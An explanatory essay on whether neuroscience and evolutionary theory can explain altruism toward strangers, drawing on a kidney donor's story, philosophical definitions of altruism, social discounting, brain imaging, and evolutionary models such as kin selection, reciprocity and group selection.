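# Can neuroscience and evolution explain altruism toward strangers and self-sacrifice?

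## What has to be explained, and what would count as explaining it

Altruism toward strangers is help that requires some sacrifice, given to people who are not the helper's relatives, friends or known group members, expecting nothing back. It includes small acts, such as an anonymous gift to charity, and extreme ones, such as donating an organ to an unknown patient or dying while trying to pull someone from a fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* traces the dispute about why people do such things back to Plato. Thomas Hobbes held in 1651 that nobody gives except "with intention of good to himself". Joseph Butler, David Hume and Adam Smith argued that people sometimes care about others directly. In 1871 Charles Darwin added a biological puzzle, since a man ready to die for his comrades would often leave no children to inherit his courage. Psychologists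 and neuroscientists have since used experiments and brain scans to study the question.

*He Donated a Kidney to a Stranger. He Says It Changed His Life* (National Kidney Foundation, 2026) describes an example of what has to be explained. In January 2024 a man named David gave a kidney to someone he had never met. He had learned about such donors years earlier from articles and podcasts, and a transplant team in Chicago spent nearly a year evaluating him. He told worried friends and family that the risks were very low, and he believed the operation would do "a lot more good than harm". Afterwards he chose not to contact the recipient, because he did not want anyone to feel they owed him thanks. He did learn that the transplant had worked and that a person connected to his recipient had gone on to donate to someone else, which he found "incredibly rewarding".

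David's donation raises three questions that are easy to confuse. Why does behaviour like his exist at all in a species shaped by natural selection? What moved him: the patient's welfare, pride, a sense of duty, or some mixture? And did he have good reason to do it? The first question is about populations over many generations, while the second is about one man's mind in 2023 and 2024. The third is normative, meaning that it concerns what a person ought to do, and David considered it himself when he weighed the harm against the good. A kind motive does not settle that question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* points out, someone can act out of real care for another person and be wrong about what would benefit them, so an observer can admire the motive and still think the act a mistake. A donor who wanted only applause could also have had excellent reasons for donating,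 since the motive would not affect whether the patient survived.

### Psychological, biological and behavioural altruism

Most philosophers, and many psychologists, define altruism by motive. Psychological altruism is acting from an ultimate desire for another's welfare, meaning that the person wants it for itself and not merely as a means to their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the term with a simple model of practical reasoning, in which a desire and a belief together produce a further desire. Suppose someone wants a stranger's life saved and believes that a donated kidney would save it. She then wants to donate, and her belief about how donors enrol makes her want to phone a transplant centre. These two further desires are instrumental, because she wants to donate and to phone only for what she thinks doing so will bring about. The chain of desires can't run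 in a circle or go back for ever, so it must start with her ultimate desires.

Psychological egoism is the view that every ultimate desire is for some benefit to oneself, such as pleasure, wealth, fame, or relief from pain. An egoist can agree that David wanted the patient to live, but will add that he wanted this for the sake of something he would get out of it.

Egoism is the claim that all ultimate desires are self-interested, so a single ultimate desire for someone else's welfare, in anyone, would refute it. But refuting egoism would not by itself establish altruism, because an ultimate desire can be neither self-interested nor altruistic. Butler pointed out that a vengeful person may want an enemy harmed for its own sake, which is neither self-interested nor kind. Similarly, a donor whose ultimate desire was to do his duty would be a counterexample to egoism without being a psychological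 altruist.

David's pleasure in the result doesn't show that he acted for the pleasure, either. One act can have several motives. A driver may slow down near playing children both for their sake and to avoid prosecution, and her caution is still partly altruistic. Egoists have sometimes tried to rule this out by argument alone. They argue that just as a hungry person wants food only for the satisfaction of eating it, a generous person must want others to be happy only for the satisfaction of seeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a parent who sets money aside so that her children will prosper long after her death. She wants them to prosper even though she will never have the satisfaction of seeing it. This refutes the claim that egoism must be true, though egoism could still be true as a matter of fact. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, describes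 a woman, Pam, who saves a man from a burning building, and notes that for the egoist she is out to benefit herself "whether she is aware of this or not". Testimony cannot refute that claim, because people can't report motives they are unaware of. David's account, published by a charity that wants more people to donate, is evidence of what he sincerely thinks moved him, but of little else.

Biologists use the word "altruism" differently, for behaviour that lowers an organism's own reproductive fitness, roughly its expected number of offspring, and raises another's, whatever the motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the extreme case of sterile workers in ant and termite colonies, which leave no offspring and spend their lives helping the queen reproduce, presumably without any conscious intention. Fitness is best counted over a whole lifetime, because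 a favour that lowers an organism's fitness now but raises it by more later is no sacrifice overall. By this standard, donating a kidney is not clearly biological altruism. If the donor has finished having children and the patient can no longer have any, the operation changes neither person's number of offspring.

Experimental economists and anthropologists also commonly speak of behavioural altruism. Clavien and Chapuisat, whose definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, apply the term to any behaviour that benefits others at a loss to the agent, with no foreseeable way for the agent to be compensated. Again, the motive does not matter, and neither does the number of offspring.

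Each kind can occur without the other two:

- **Psychological only.** A man falls ill and phones the theatre so that someone else can use his ticket. He does it purely for another's sake, but he could not have used the ticket, so he bears no cost and nobody's fitness changes.
- **Biological only.** Imagine a nanny who takes a live-in post purely for the salary and has no children as a result, while her work allows her employers to have a third. She lowers her own fitness and raises theirs. She is also fully paid, and the pay is all she wants.
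- **Behavioural only.** Imagine a retired man, past having children, who secretly pays the heating bill of a stranger as old as himself. He does it because he thinks God commands it, and he expects no reward in this life or another. He bears a cost and gets nothing back, yet his ultimate desire is to obey.

So nobody can infer a motive from a fitness effect, although writers on evolution have often tried. The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed". The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson replied in 1998 that natural selection could well produce people who care about others for their own sake. Parents who want their children to do well will probably raise more of them than parents who only pretend to. The parents who care are psychological altruists, but their care is not altruism in the biologist's sense,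 because it increases their own fitness. Calling genes "selfish" does not change this. Any trait that evolves by natural selection does so because the genes behind it become more common, so a critic who calls helpful behaviour "really selfish" for that reason is reserving the word "altruistic" for behaviour that cannot evolve by natural selection.

Some philosophers think the separation is too clean. Piccinini and Schulz (2019), discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, want the origin of a desire to count as well as its content. Suppose adults praised a boy every time he helped someone, until he came to want other people's welfare for itself. Piccinini and Schulz would call his altruism "non-classical", because learning from reward is a mechanism that evolved for the learner's own benefit. They reserve "classical" for altruistic desires with no such source, such as an innate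 concern for unrelated members of one's group. On the simpler definition, which considers only a desire's content, he is a psychological altruist wherever the desire came from. That definition has the practical advantage of letting researchers ask what someone wants before they know how he came to want it.

### Evolutionary and mechanistic explanation

Biologists already have a distinction that fits the first two questions about David. *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* distinguishes "ultimate" explanations, of why a behaviour exists, from "proximate" explanations, of how it works. The two complement each other, and the paper notes that some research on the evolution of cooperation has confused them. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends abandoning the term "ultimate cause" because biologists have used it for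 both historical causes and adaptive functions. The term is also confusing in discussions of altruism, because an ultimate desire is part of a person's psychology and so belongs to the proximate side.

An evolutionary explanation describes why a trait spread or persisted in a population. An example is "People help strangers because ancestors known to be helpful found more partners." A mechanistic explanation describes how the parts of a system, here the brain, produce a behaviour. An example is "People help strangers because helping feels good." Both claims could be true, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

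Kidney donation needs both kinds of explanation. Surgeons had no success with living donors until the 1950s, so natural selection cannot have favoured donating kidneys as such. An evolutionary explanation has to identify something older and more general, perhaps a readiness to respond to need, and then explain why it extends to people who are not kin and will never return the help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the same difficulty with adoption. Parents who adopt instead of having their own children lower their fitness, usually for an unrelated child, and receive little reciprocal benefit. Even if it succeeded, such an explanation would cover only a capacity that most people share. To explain why David volunteered when nearly everyone else who hears about donation does not, one has to look at differences between individuals.

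### How strong a claim reductionism makes

People who say that neuroscience "explains" morality can mean very different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* describes reducing one thing to another as holding that the first is nothing over and above the second, or that the second explains the first. The same encyclopedia's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) separates claims about what exists, about explanation, and about method. For moral motives, three claims of increasing strength matter.

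The modest claim is that moral motives are realised in brains. Whenever someone wants a stranger to live, some state of that person's brain constitutes that desire. Neuroscientists generally take this for granted, and so do many philosophers who reject reduction. Non-reductive physicalists, for example, hold that every particular thought or desire is a physical event, but that the categories of psychology do not correspond to those of physical science.

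The claim that neural facts fully explain moral motives is much more ambitious. The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the best-known account of what this would take. One science reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's laws, with the help of "bridge principles" that connect the two vocabularies. For example, to reduce the generalisation that people who feel concern for a victim are more likely to help, a neuroscientist would need laws about brain activity, a bridge principle linking "concern for a victim" to a specified type of neural state, and a derivation of the generalisation from the two. Nobody has this for any moral motive. Non-reductive physicalists doubt that the bridge principle exists, since concern might take different neural forms in different donors. Most brain research on altruism has the smaller aim of finding parts of the brain that influence helping,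 and it can succeed even if full reduction never does.

Another objection is that brain measurements leave out how people understand themselves. Hvid (2015) makes it in a working paper, *Does social neuroscience facilitate an autistic understanding of prosocial behaviour?*, using arguments from the philosopher Charles Taylor. The objection has some force, because David's wish that nobody should feel indebted to him is a reason, and a picture of blood flow does not show it. But a reductionist can reply that David's understanding of himself is also realised in his brain, so the objection is stronger against present methods than against the claim in principle. Hvid also gives a more practical warning, citing a 2008 study in which Weisberg and colleagues found that non-experts are more satisfied with explanations of psychological phenomena that contain neuroscience, even when the neuroscience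 is irrelevant.

The boldest claim is that science could define moral concepts such as "duty" or "ought" in neural terms, or replace them with neural concepts. A definition would keep the original concept, as physicists kept heat after identifying it with molecular motion, while a replacement would discard it, as chemists discarded phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning things released. Someone could believe that a finished brain science will explain why David judged the operation worth the risk but deny that it will show whether he judged correctly. Philosophers disagree about whether any neural definition of "ought" would let brain science do both.

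### Empathy, empathic concern and personal distress

Explaining what moved David partly means explaining what he felt, and the word "empathy" is almost as ambiguous as "altruism". Three people who see a car hit a cyclist might each react differently. The first feels a jolt of pain in her own leg. This is empathy in the narrow sense, the sharing or mirroring of another person's feeling. The second feels sorry for the cyclist and wants him out of pain. This is empathic concern, a feeling for someone in need that is directed at their welfare. The third feels sick and wants to be somewhere else. This is personal distress, a person's own discomfort at another's suffering. One person can feel all three at once.

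Researchers use "empathy" to mean different things. The psychologist Daniel Batson, who ran the best-known experiments on helping motives, uses it for what this report calls empathic concern, which includes feelings such as compassion, warmth and tenderness. He classes alarm, upset and anxiety as personal distress. In many brain-imaging studies, "empathy" means sharing another person's pain.

Concern and distress are relieved in different ways. A distressed bystander can feel better by helping or by walking away, but concern is for the cyclist's welfare, which walking away does not improve. Experimenters can test this difference, but it does not yet refute egoism, because concern may itself be unpleasant, and a person might help to get rid of it. Researchers also measure distress by questionnaire, as a lasting tendency to become absorbed in one's own upset during emergencies. Rhoads, Vekaria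 and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, found that people who had given a kidney to a stranger had less of this tendency than a comparison group.

### Social discounting

A different approach puts a number on how much other people's gains count in someone's choices. Jones and Rachlin, in *Social Discounting* (2006), asked how much money people would forgo so that another person could have $75. The amount fell as the other person became more socially distant, steeply at first and then more gently. This decline is social discounting, and the usual formula for it is

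v = V/(1 + kN)

Here v is the amount a person will give up for a recipient, V is the undiscounted value, N is the recipient's social distance, and k measures how steeply the person discounts. In Rhoads and colleagues' version of the task, participants imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them, from their closest friend or relative at number 1 to someone at number 100 whose name they might not know. For each of seven positions on the list, they made nine choices between keeping and giving up a sum of money. The researchers estimated v from the point at which a participant switched from one option to the other.

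The table applies the formula to illustrative numbers, with V set to 80. The last column instead uses an exponential curve, v = Ve^(−kN). *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses* reports that Jones and Rachlin found this curve fit their data less well.

| Social distance N | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.01 | Exponential, k = 0.05 |
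|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (closest person) | 76.2 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
| 20 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 29.4 |
| 50 | 22.9 | 53.3 | 6.6 |
| 100 (stranger) | 13.3 | 40.0 | 0.5 |

With k at 0.05, a person who would give up about 76 for a best friend would give up about 13 for a stranger. The amount falls to half of V at N = 1/k, here the twentieth person on the list. The hyperbolic curve flattens out, so the stranger still receives something, whereas an exponential curve falls by the same proportion at every step and leaves the stranger almost nothing. Someone with a k of 0.01 would still give up half of V for the last person on the list, so a low k is one way to describe an unusually generous person.

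The formula summarises choices without identifying the motives behind them, so the 13 could come from care, duty or habit. The person at number 100 is also someone the participant may recognise, and so is closer than a transplant patient whom the donor will never meet. The curve for money does not apply to pain. If it did, people would rather see a stranger hurt than be hurt themselves, but *Social discounting of pain* reviews experiments in which participants accepted pain to spare an anonymous person they would never meet again, and some paid more to relieve another participant's pain than similar pain of their own.

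### Brain regions and functional MRI

Studies of altruism often focus on the same few parts of the brain. Each has many functions, and these descriptions cover only the ones most relevant to helping.

- **Amygdala:** a cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe, important for learning about threats and for responding to signs of fear in others.
- **Anterior insula:** the front of a fold of cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain, active when people sense their own bodily states, including pain, and when they see others in pain.
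- **Anterior cingulate cortex:** a strip on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, involved in the unpleasantness of pain and in weighing effort and conflict.
- **Ventromedial prefrontal cortex:** the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, where activity tracks how much a person values the options in a choice.
- **Temporoparietal junction:** the area above and behind the ear where two lobes meet, active when people work out what someone else believes or intends.
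- **Hypothalamus:** a small structure at the base of the brain that regulates hormones and basic drives and produces oxytocin, a hormone central to the philosopher Patricia Churchland's theory of how morality began.
- **Periaqueductal grey:** a column of cells in the midbrain that helps to control pain, defensive reactions and, in other mammals, care of the young.

Much of the human evidence about these regions comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (functional MRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen rather than the firing of neurons. When neurons in some spot become more active, nearby vessels deliver more oxygen than the neurons use. Blood with more oxygen disturbs the scanner's magnetic field less, so the signal from that spot rises slightly, peaking about five seconds later. The scanner measures the signal in small cubes of tissue, typically two or three millimetres across,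 each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers compare the signal in two conditions, for example while a volunteer watches someone receive a painful shock and while she watches a harmless touch. A difference shows that activity in a region goes along with watching pain. To find out whether helping depends on that region, researchers have to study people with damage there, or change its activity and see whether behaviour changes.

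## Evolutionary models: how helping at a cost can spread

Natural selection ought to remove biological altruism by making any inherited tendency towards it rarer in each generation. Biologists have nonetheless used models to find several conditions under which it can spread. The modeller specifies who helps whom, what the helper loses and how individuals reproduce, then calculates whether helpers become a larger or smaller share of the population.

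*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) states several of these conditions using the same two quantities. A cooperator gives up an amount of fitness c (the cost) so that another individual gains a larger amount b (the benefit). A defector gives up nothing and provides no benefit. If two individuals meet only once, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators gain b − c each and two defectors gain nothing, but when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains b and the cooperator loses c. Defecting gives the higher payoff whatever the other individual does, so cooperation can spread only if something directs its benefits towards other cooperators or back to the helper. In the examples below, c is 1 and b is 3 unless stated otherwise.

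### Kin selection

The British biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection can favour helping relatives, because relatives tend to carry the same genes. His rule is

rb > c

Here r is the coefficient of relatedness. Clavien and Chapuisat (2012), in *Altruism – A Philosophical Analysis*, explain it as the probability that helper and recipient both carry the gene for altruism, compared with the population average. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Helping a sibling passes the test because 1/2 × 3 is 1.5, which is more than 1, but helping a cousin fails because 1/8 × 3 is only 0.375. For an unrelated recipient r is 0, so rb is 0 however large the benefit, and selection works against helping. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would jump into a river for two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers he would have to save to offset the genetic loss from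 his own death.

Kin selection explains sterile ants well but predicts no sacrifice for strangers. It could still produce some help for non-relatives by accident, because animals may direct help to kin by helping whoever lives nearby, and those neighbours will sometimes be unrelated.

Hamilton later argued that kinship was only one way to satisfy the rule. In a 1975 passage that Skyrms (2002) quotes, he wrote that altruism needs "correlation between interactants". Altruists could end up together because they are related, because they recognise one another, or because the gene for altruism also affects where they choose to live. Biologists call the recognition case a "green beard", after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and a tendency to help anyone else who has one. Clavien and Chapuisat note that real examples are rare. Helping an unrelated green beard is a waste for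 every other gene in the helper's body, so selection favours any mutation that prevents it.

### Reciprocity, reputation and signals

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that helping can also spread among non-relatives if the recipient later returns the help. Vampire bats, for example, feed other members of their group, which feed them in return after a successful night's hunting.

The condition for this follows from a short calculation. Suppose that after each round there is a probability w that the same two individuals play again. A "tit-for-tat" player cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did last. Two such players can expect 1/(1 − w) rounds, so each earns (b − c)/(1 − w). A player who always defects takes b from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat does better when (b − c)/(1 − w) is larger than b, which simplifies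 to

w > c/b

When b is 3 and c is 1, the condition holds only if the players have a better than one in three chance of meeting again. If they will never meet again, w is 0 and the condition fails. Trivers called this kind of helping "reciprocal altruism", but it is not biological altruism, because the helper gains in the long run.

Indirect reciprocity replaces the chance of meeting again with the chance, q, of knowing the other's reputation. Suppose cooperators refuse to help anyone they know to be a defector. Two cooperators still earn b − c from each other, while a defector gets help only from those who have not heard about him, and so expects b(1 − q). Cooperation does better when

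q > c/b

Indirect reciprocity extends help to people the helper has never met, as long as someone sees the help and tells others. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) explains that earlier models suggested this works only if information about people's conduct is reliable and public. Otherwise, people who share the same norm can disagree about who deserves help, and cooperation can break down.

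People also pass kindness on by helping one person after receiving help from another. Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2016), in *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity*, note that field observations and experiments have found such chains, but that in theory they cannot last because a defector who accepts help without passing it on does better than anyone who passes it on.

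A helper may also gain by showing that he has resources to spare. Biologists associate this idea, called costly signalling, with Amotz Zahavi's work in 1975. An individual advertises himself as a good mate or partner by spending resources in a way that only someone with plenty of them could manage. The recipient's identity hardly matters, so this is one of the few models in which helping a stranger works as well as helping anyone else. But a signal needs an audience, which an anonymous gift lacks if the giver never mentions it. David's kidney donation had an audience even though the recipient did not know him, because his friends and family knew about it and a charity published his story.

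### Selection between groups

Reciprocity and signalling work by returning a benefit to the helper. Group selection can favour helpers who get less back than they give, provided that groups with more of them do better. *Levels of Selection* (Wilson 1989) gives a numerical example that Wilson and Elliott Sober reused in their 1998 book *Unto Others*. Every individual has a baseline of 10 offspring. Each altruist gives up 1 and provides 5 extra to another member of its group, chosen at random. Offspring are the same type as their parent.

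In a single group of 50 altruists and 50 selfish individuals, the altruists have fewer offspring on average. Each individual would have 10 offspring without any helping. An altruist gives up 1 of these, and its help adds 5 offspring in total among the other 99 members. Each altruist therefore gains an average of 2.47 from the 49 other altruists (49 × 5/99) and ends up with 11.47. A selfish individual gives up none and can receive help from all 50 altruists, so it has 12.53. In the next generation, the share of altruists falls from 50 to 47.8 per cent.

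Wilson then divided an equal mix of the two types unevenly between two groups of 100.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists before selection | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Offspring per altruist | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
| Offspring per selfish individual | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
| Total offspring | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| Altruists among offspring | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

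Selfish individuals have about one more offspring than altruists in each group, so the altruists' share falls within both groups. But their share of the combined population rises because most altruists live in the group that produces more offspring.

The Price equation, which the American George Price published in 1970, separates the two effects. For groups of equal size it can be written

W̄Δp = Cov(Wᵢ, pᵢ) + E(WᵢΔpᵢ)

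Here pᵢ is the share of altruists in group i, Wᵢ is the average number of offspring per member of that group, W̄ is the average for the whole population, and Δ means the change over one generation. The covariance term measures whether groups with more altruists produce more offspring. The other term is the average change inside groups, weighted by how many offspring each group has.

In Wilson's example, the two groups average 10.8 and 13.2 offspring per member, and the population averages 12. The group with more offspring per member also has a larger share of altruists. Each group differs from the population average by 1.2 offspring per member and by 0.3 in its share of altruists, so the covariance is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. Dividing this by 12 gives a gain of 3.0 percentage points from selection between groups. The same calculation for the changes within groups gives a loss of 1.4 points. The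 net gain of 1.6 points raises the share of altruists in the population from 50 to 51.6 per cent.

The result depends on how unevenly the altruists are spread across the groups. If the groups had started with 30 and 70 per cent altruists instead of 20 and 80, the altruists' overall share would have fallen from 50 to 49.5 per cent. For altruism to spread, the groups must also mix from time to time or compete to found new ones. If they stayed apart for good, the altruists' share would keep falling within each group. Richard Dawkins called this problem "subversion from within". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by the end of the 1960s most biologists thought it was the main weakness of group selection as an explanation of altruism, since one selfish mutant is enough to start the decline.

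Biologists still dispute whether group selection differs from kin selection, but mathematically the two methods give the same answer. In Wilson's example, a randomly chosen groupmate is an altruist about 68 per cent of the time for an altruist, but only 32 per cent of the time for a selfish individual. The difference, about 0.35, is r, the relatedness term in Hamilton's rule, even though the group members need not be family. Multiplying r by the benefit of 5 gives about 1.8, which is more than the cost of 1, so altruism spreads. Clavien and Chapuisat point out that several authors have used the Price equation to prove this equivalence in general.

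Wilson accepted that biologists can get the right answer by averaging each type's offspring across groups, but he objected to calling the result "individual selection", because that label would fit anything that evolves. He considered kin selection itself a form of selection between groups. In a family of ten siblings, half of whom carry a gene for helping siblings, the non-helpers always do better than the helpers, because they receive help and give none. The gene spreads only because families with more helpers raise more offspring. The disagreement is also partly about the word "altruism". Group selectionists often include "weak" altruism, in which an individual does worse than his neighbours but better than if he had done nothing. Clavien and Chapuisat's example is an individual who builds a flood wall around a shared nest.

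Which side is right makes little difference to explaining help for strangers. Under either method, helping can spread only if helpers benefit other helpers more than they would by chance. Someone who chose recipients at random from the whole population would not meet this condition.

### Sacrifice for the group and hostility to outsiders

In Wilson's example the more productive group has more offspring, but real groups can also fight. The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles modelled this in 2007. Each agent in their simulations inherits a tendency to be either altruistic or selfish towards its own group, and either tolerant of outsiders or "parochial", meaning hostile to them. Both altruism and parochialism put an agent at a disadvantage, because altruists give up resources to help their groupmates and parochial agents miss the gains from dealing peacefully with outsiders. Agents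 that are both altruistic and parochial fight for the group and may die doing so. Neither trait could spread alone, but the two could spread together because hostility made wars more likely and groups with many parochial altruists tended to win them.

This model is a possible answer to Darwin's question about the man who is ready to die for his comrades, but it gives no reason to expect him to die for someone on the other side. In the model, a fighter's sacrifice benefits his own group and harms outsiders. An agent who helped outsiders would strengthen his group's rivals.

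Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, tested how well competition between groups explains cooperation, alone and combined with reciprocity. In their simulations, a player could give a partner any part of an endowment, the gift was worth double to the partner, and the partner could respond in the same way. On its own, competition between groups rarely produced cooperation. It did so only when few individuals migrated, the richer group almost always won, and the gains from cooperating stayed in the group until the contest.

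Repeated interaction alone did no better. Cooperative strategies spread at first, but then lost ground to what Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous reciprocity, answering small gifts with slightly larger ones and large gifts with slightly smaller ones. Players who always gave back less than they received then took over. Combining repeated interaction with competition between groups produced high cooperation under a wide range of conditions, because the competition kept cooperative groups from breaking down. But this cooperation was within groups, and strategies towards outsiders stayed ungenerous.

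Efferson and colleagues then had people from two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, play the game once. Players made larger first gifts to members of their own group than to outsiders. They also tended to return more than they received from their own group and less than they received from outsiders. Only the combined model reliably predicted this pattern. The experiment is good evidence about how these people treat members of a known neighbouring group, but people may respond differently to a patient on a transplant list, who belongs to no rival group.

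### Cultural group selection

Group selection is weak when groups are alike, and migration tends to make them genetically alike. But culture may keep them different. If newcomers and children adopt the local customs, a group can keep them even while many people move in and out.

Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, explains how selection could act on such differences. Repeated interaction can sustain many conventions, some more cooperative than others. Suppose one group's custom is to cooperate with a new partner straight away, while another's is to defect in the first round and then cooperate. Under some conditions each custom is stable once most people follow it, and a group in isolation is as likely to settle on one as on the other. But members of the group that cooperates immediately earn more, so when the groups compete, that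 group should tend to win and its custom should spread. Meanwhile genetic selection would favour what Zefferman calls a norm psychology, a readiness to learn and follow whatever norms one's society has.

This makes help for strangers depend on local norms. A society whose members gain a lot from dealing with strangers might develop a norm of treating them well. Zefferman cites economic games that Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran in 15 small-scale societies. A society's participation in markets and how much its members gained from cooperating in daily life were much better predictors of how people played than individual characteristics were. This fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler idea that people who trade with strangers learn to treat them fairly, which doesn't require competition between groups.

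### Three explanations of anonymous one-off help

Many people give to strangers even when kinship, reciprocity and reputation seem irrelevant. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* (2016) gives the example of tipping a waiter in a foreign town one will never visit again. In the laboratory version, the dictator game, a player decides how to split money with an anonymous stranger he will not meet, and players often give some of it away. Researchers have proposed at least four explanations, including cultural norms.

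One explanation is that such help is a misfire. People's social instincts evolved in small groups, where they would meet almost everyone again, but now operate in cities and laboratories, where that is no longer true. A misfire need not involve a false belief. People who use contraception still want sex even though they know it will not lead to children. Similarly, David could know that the patient would never repay him and still respond to the patient's need.

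Evidence about foragers gives this some support, since hunter-gatherers normally meet the same people repeatedly over decades. But people clearly distinguish a single encounter from a lasting relationship, and *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (2021) cites experiments indicating that they understand how repetition changes incentives. An instinct that all humans share also cannot, without help from culture, explain why societies differ so much in how generously their members play economic games. And a misfiring instinct is a more plausible explanation for a tip, which takes seconds, than for a donation that involves almost a year of medical evaluation.

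Help for strangers could instead be a by-product of abilities that selection favoured for other reasons. General concern for others, perhaps originating in parental care, might respond to need wherever it appears, and reasoning might extend it further. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1981 that once people can justify their conduct to others, they find it hard to explain why their own group's interests should count for more than those of others. Unlike the misfire explanation, this one does not require the environment to have changed. Our ancestors would have helped strangers too, as long as such help was too rare, or reduced the helper's survival and reproduction too little, for selection to remove it.

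The by-product explanation covers cases that the other models do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who wants to help a stray cat at the side of the road. The cat is not kin, will not return the favour and cannot tell others about it. Piccinini and Schulz likewise allow for altruistic desires that arose by accident. The explanation's weakness is that it fits almost any kind of help. To test it, researchers would need to check whether help for strangers depends on the same mechanisms as care for children or friends, and whether it follows signs of need more closely than chances of repayment.

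The third explanation is that people can never be sure an encounter is a one-off. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters*, simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. The agents met in pairs, some for one round and others for many, and each received an imperfect clue about which kind of meeting it was in. An agent could play tit-for-tat or defect throughout.

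In one set of simulations, agents used the clue to judge as accurately as possible whether a meeting was a one-off, and selection acted on how often they cooperated when they believed it was. At first, they almost never cooperated in such meetings. When the benefit was three times the cost and half of all meetings were repeated, agents who believed a meeting was a one-off were wrong 16 per cent of the time. They still evolved to cooperate in 87 per cent of the meetings they believed were one-offs if repeated meetings lasted 5 rounds on average, and in 96 per cent if they lasted 10.

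A rough calculation shows why. Over ten rounds with a tit-for-tat partner, cooperating earns 17 more than defecting (20 against 3). In a one-off meeting, cooperating loses 1. If an agent has a 16 per cent chance of being in a repeated meeting, its expected gain from cooperating is 0.16 × 17, or about 2.7, against an expected loss of 0.84. With clearer clues, that chance fell to 7 per cent. The expected gain is then about 1.2 against a loss of 0.93, and agents evolved to cooperate only 47 per cent of the time.

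Zefferman replicated the model and found that the result depends on the strategies available. In Delton and colleagues' version, an agent who defects once must go on defecting, so a mistaken defection ruins the relationship. When Zefferman allowed agents to defect in the first round and cooperate afterwards, one-off cooperation fell. He then combined a more careful version of this strategy with a forgiving one, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. One-off cooperation practically disappeared under all 750 combinations of conditions that Delton and colleagues had used, because agents lose little by defecting first when their partners forgive.

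Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied that a mistaken defection still loses an agent far more than a mistaken kindness does, and that cultural selection is unnecessary. The size of that difference depends on how forgiving ancestral people were, which they assume rather than explain. Zimmermann and Efferson criticised the model on different grounds, arguing that once it specifies the agents' psychology fully enough to give definite results, the agents behave as unbiased rational agents would. On that analysis, cooperating is a good bet, and no evolved bias towards generosity is needed to explain it.

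The uncertainty explanation suits small favours to someone the helper might meet again, but it fits extreme cases poorly. A kidney recipient who does not know the donor's name has no way to return the favour, and a rescuer who dies in the attempt cannot benefit from future cooperation.

### From a possible history to a motive

All these models show that a trait could have evolved under certain conditions. To show that it did evolve that way, researchers would need evidence that our ancestors met those conditions, and much of it is missing. Efferson and colleagues note that little is known about how often people moved between ancestral groups, or who moved. Even a good estimate of how common and deadly ancient wars were would not settle the role of group selection, which also depends on which groups fought each other and who died.

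The models also do not identify a motive. In Delton and colleagues' second set of simulations, agents always defected if they believed that a meeting was a one-off, and selection acted on how much evidence they needed before they believed it. They evolved to need so much that they cooperated in about 60 per cent of true one-offs. So the same selection pressure can produce agents who help even though they know they will get nothing back, or agents who help because they still expect a return, and an observer could not tell which kind they were by watching them cooperate.

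## Animal experiments on care, oxytocin and helping

The evolutionary models do not describe what happens in the brain of an animal that helps. Biologists can study this more directly in rodents than in people, because they can delete a gene or silence a group of neurons and see whether the helping stops. Two theories connect this research to human altruism. According to both, concern for others began with parents caring for their young, but the theories differ on how it came to include strangers.

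### From care for offspring to care for others

Patricia Churchland set out the first theory in *Braintrust* (2011) and developed it in *Conscience* (2019). She starts with the circuits that get an animal to look after itself by making hunger, cold and injury unpleasant. In an address to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, published in 2016, she explained why mammals came to use these circuits to care for others. Gram for gram, a warm-blooded animal has to eat ten times as much as a cold-blooded one. Mammals coped partly by becoming better learners, born with immature brains that could adapt to their surroundings. But such infants are helpless, so selection favoured mothers whose self-maintenance circuits also responded to the needs of their young. A mother rat therefore looks after her pups' food and safety as well as her own.

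In the next step, further genetic changes extended this care to mates, kin, friends and sometimes strangers, though Churchland says it reaches people outside the family "less intensely". Oxytocin, which is central to this step, works with other hormones and the brain's own opioids. It lowers the stress response, so an animal can relax among companions it trusts. Churchland's main example is that injecting oxytocin into the brain of a virgin sheep makes her behave like a mother towards a lamb. In the last step, the young learn their group's social norms by imitation and by trial and error, because approval feels good and disapproval feels bad. Conscience develops as the brain absorbs these norms.

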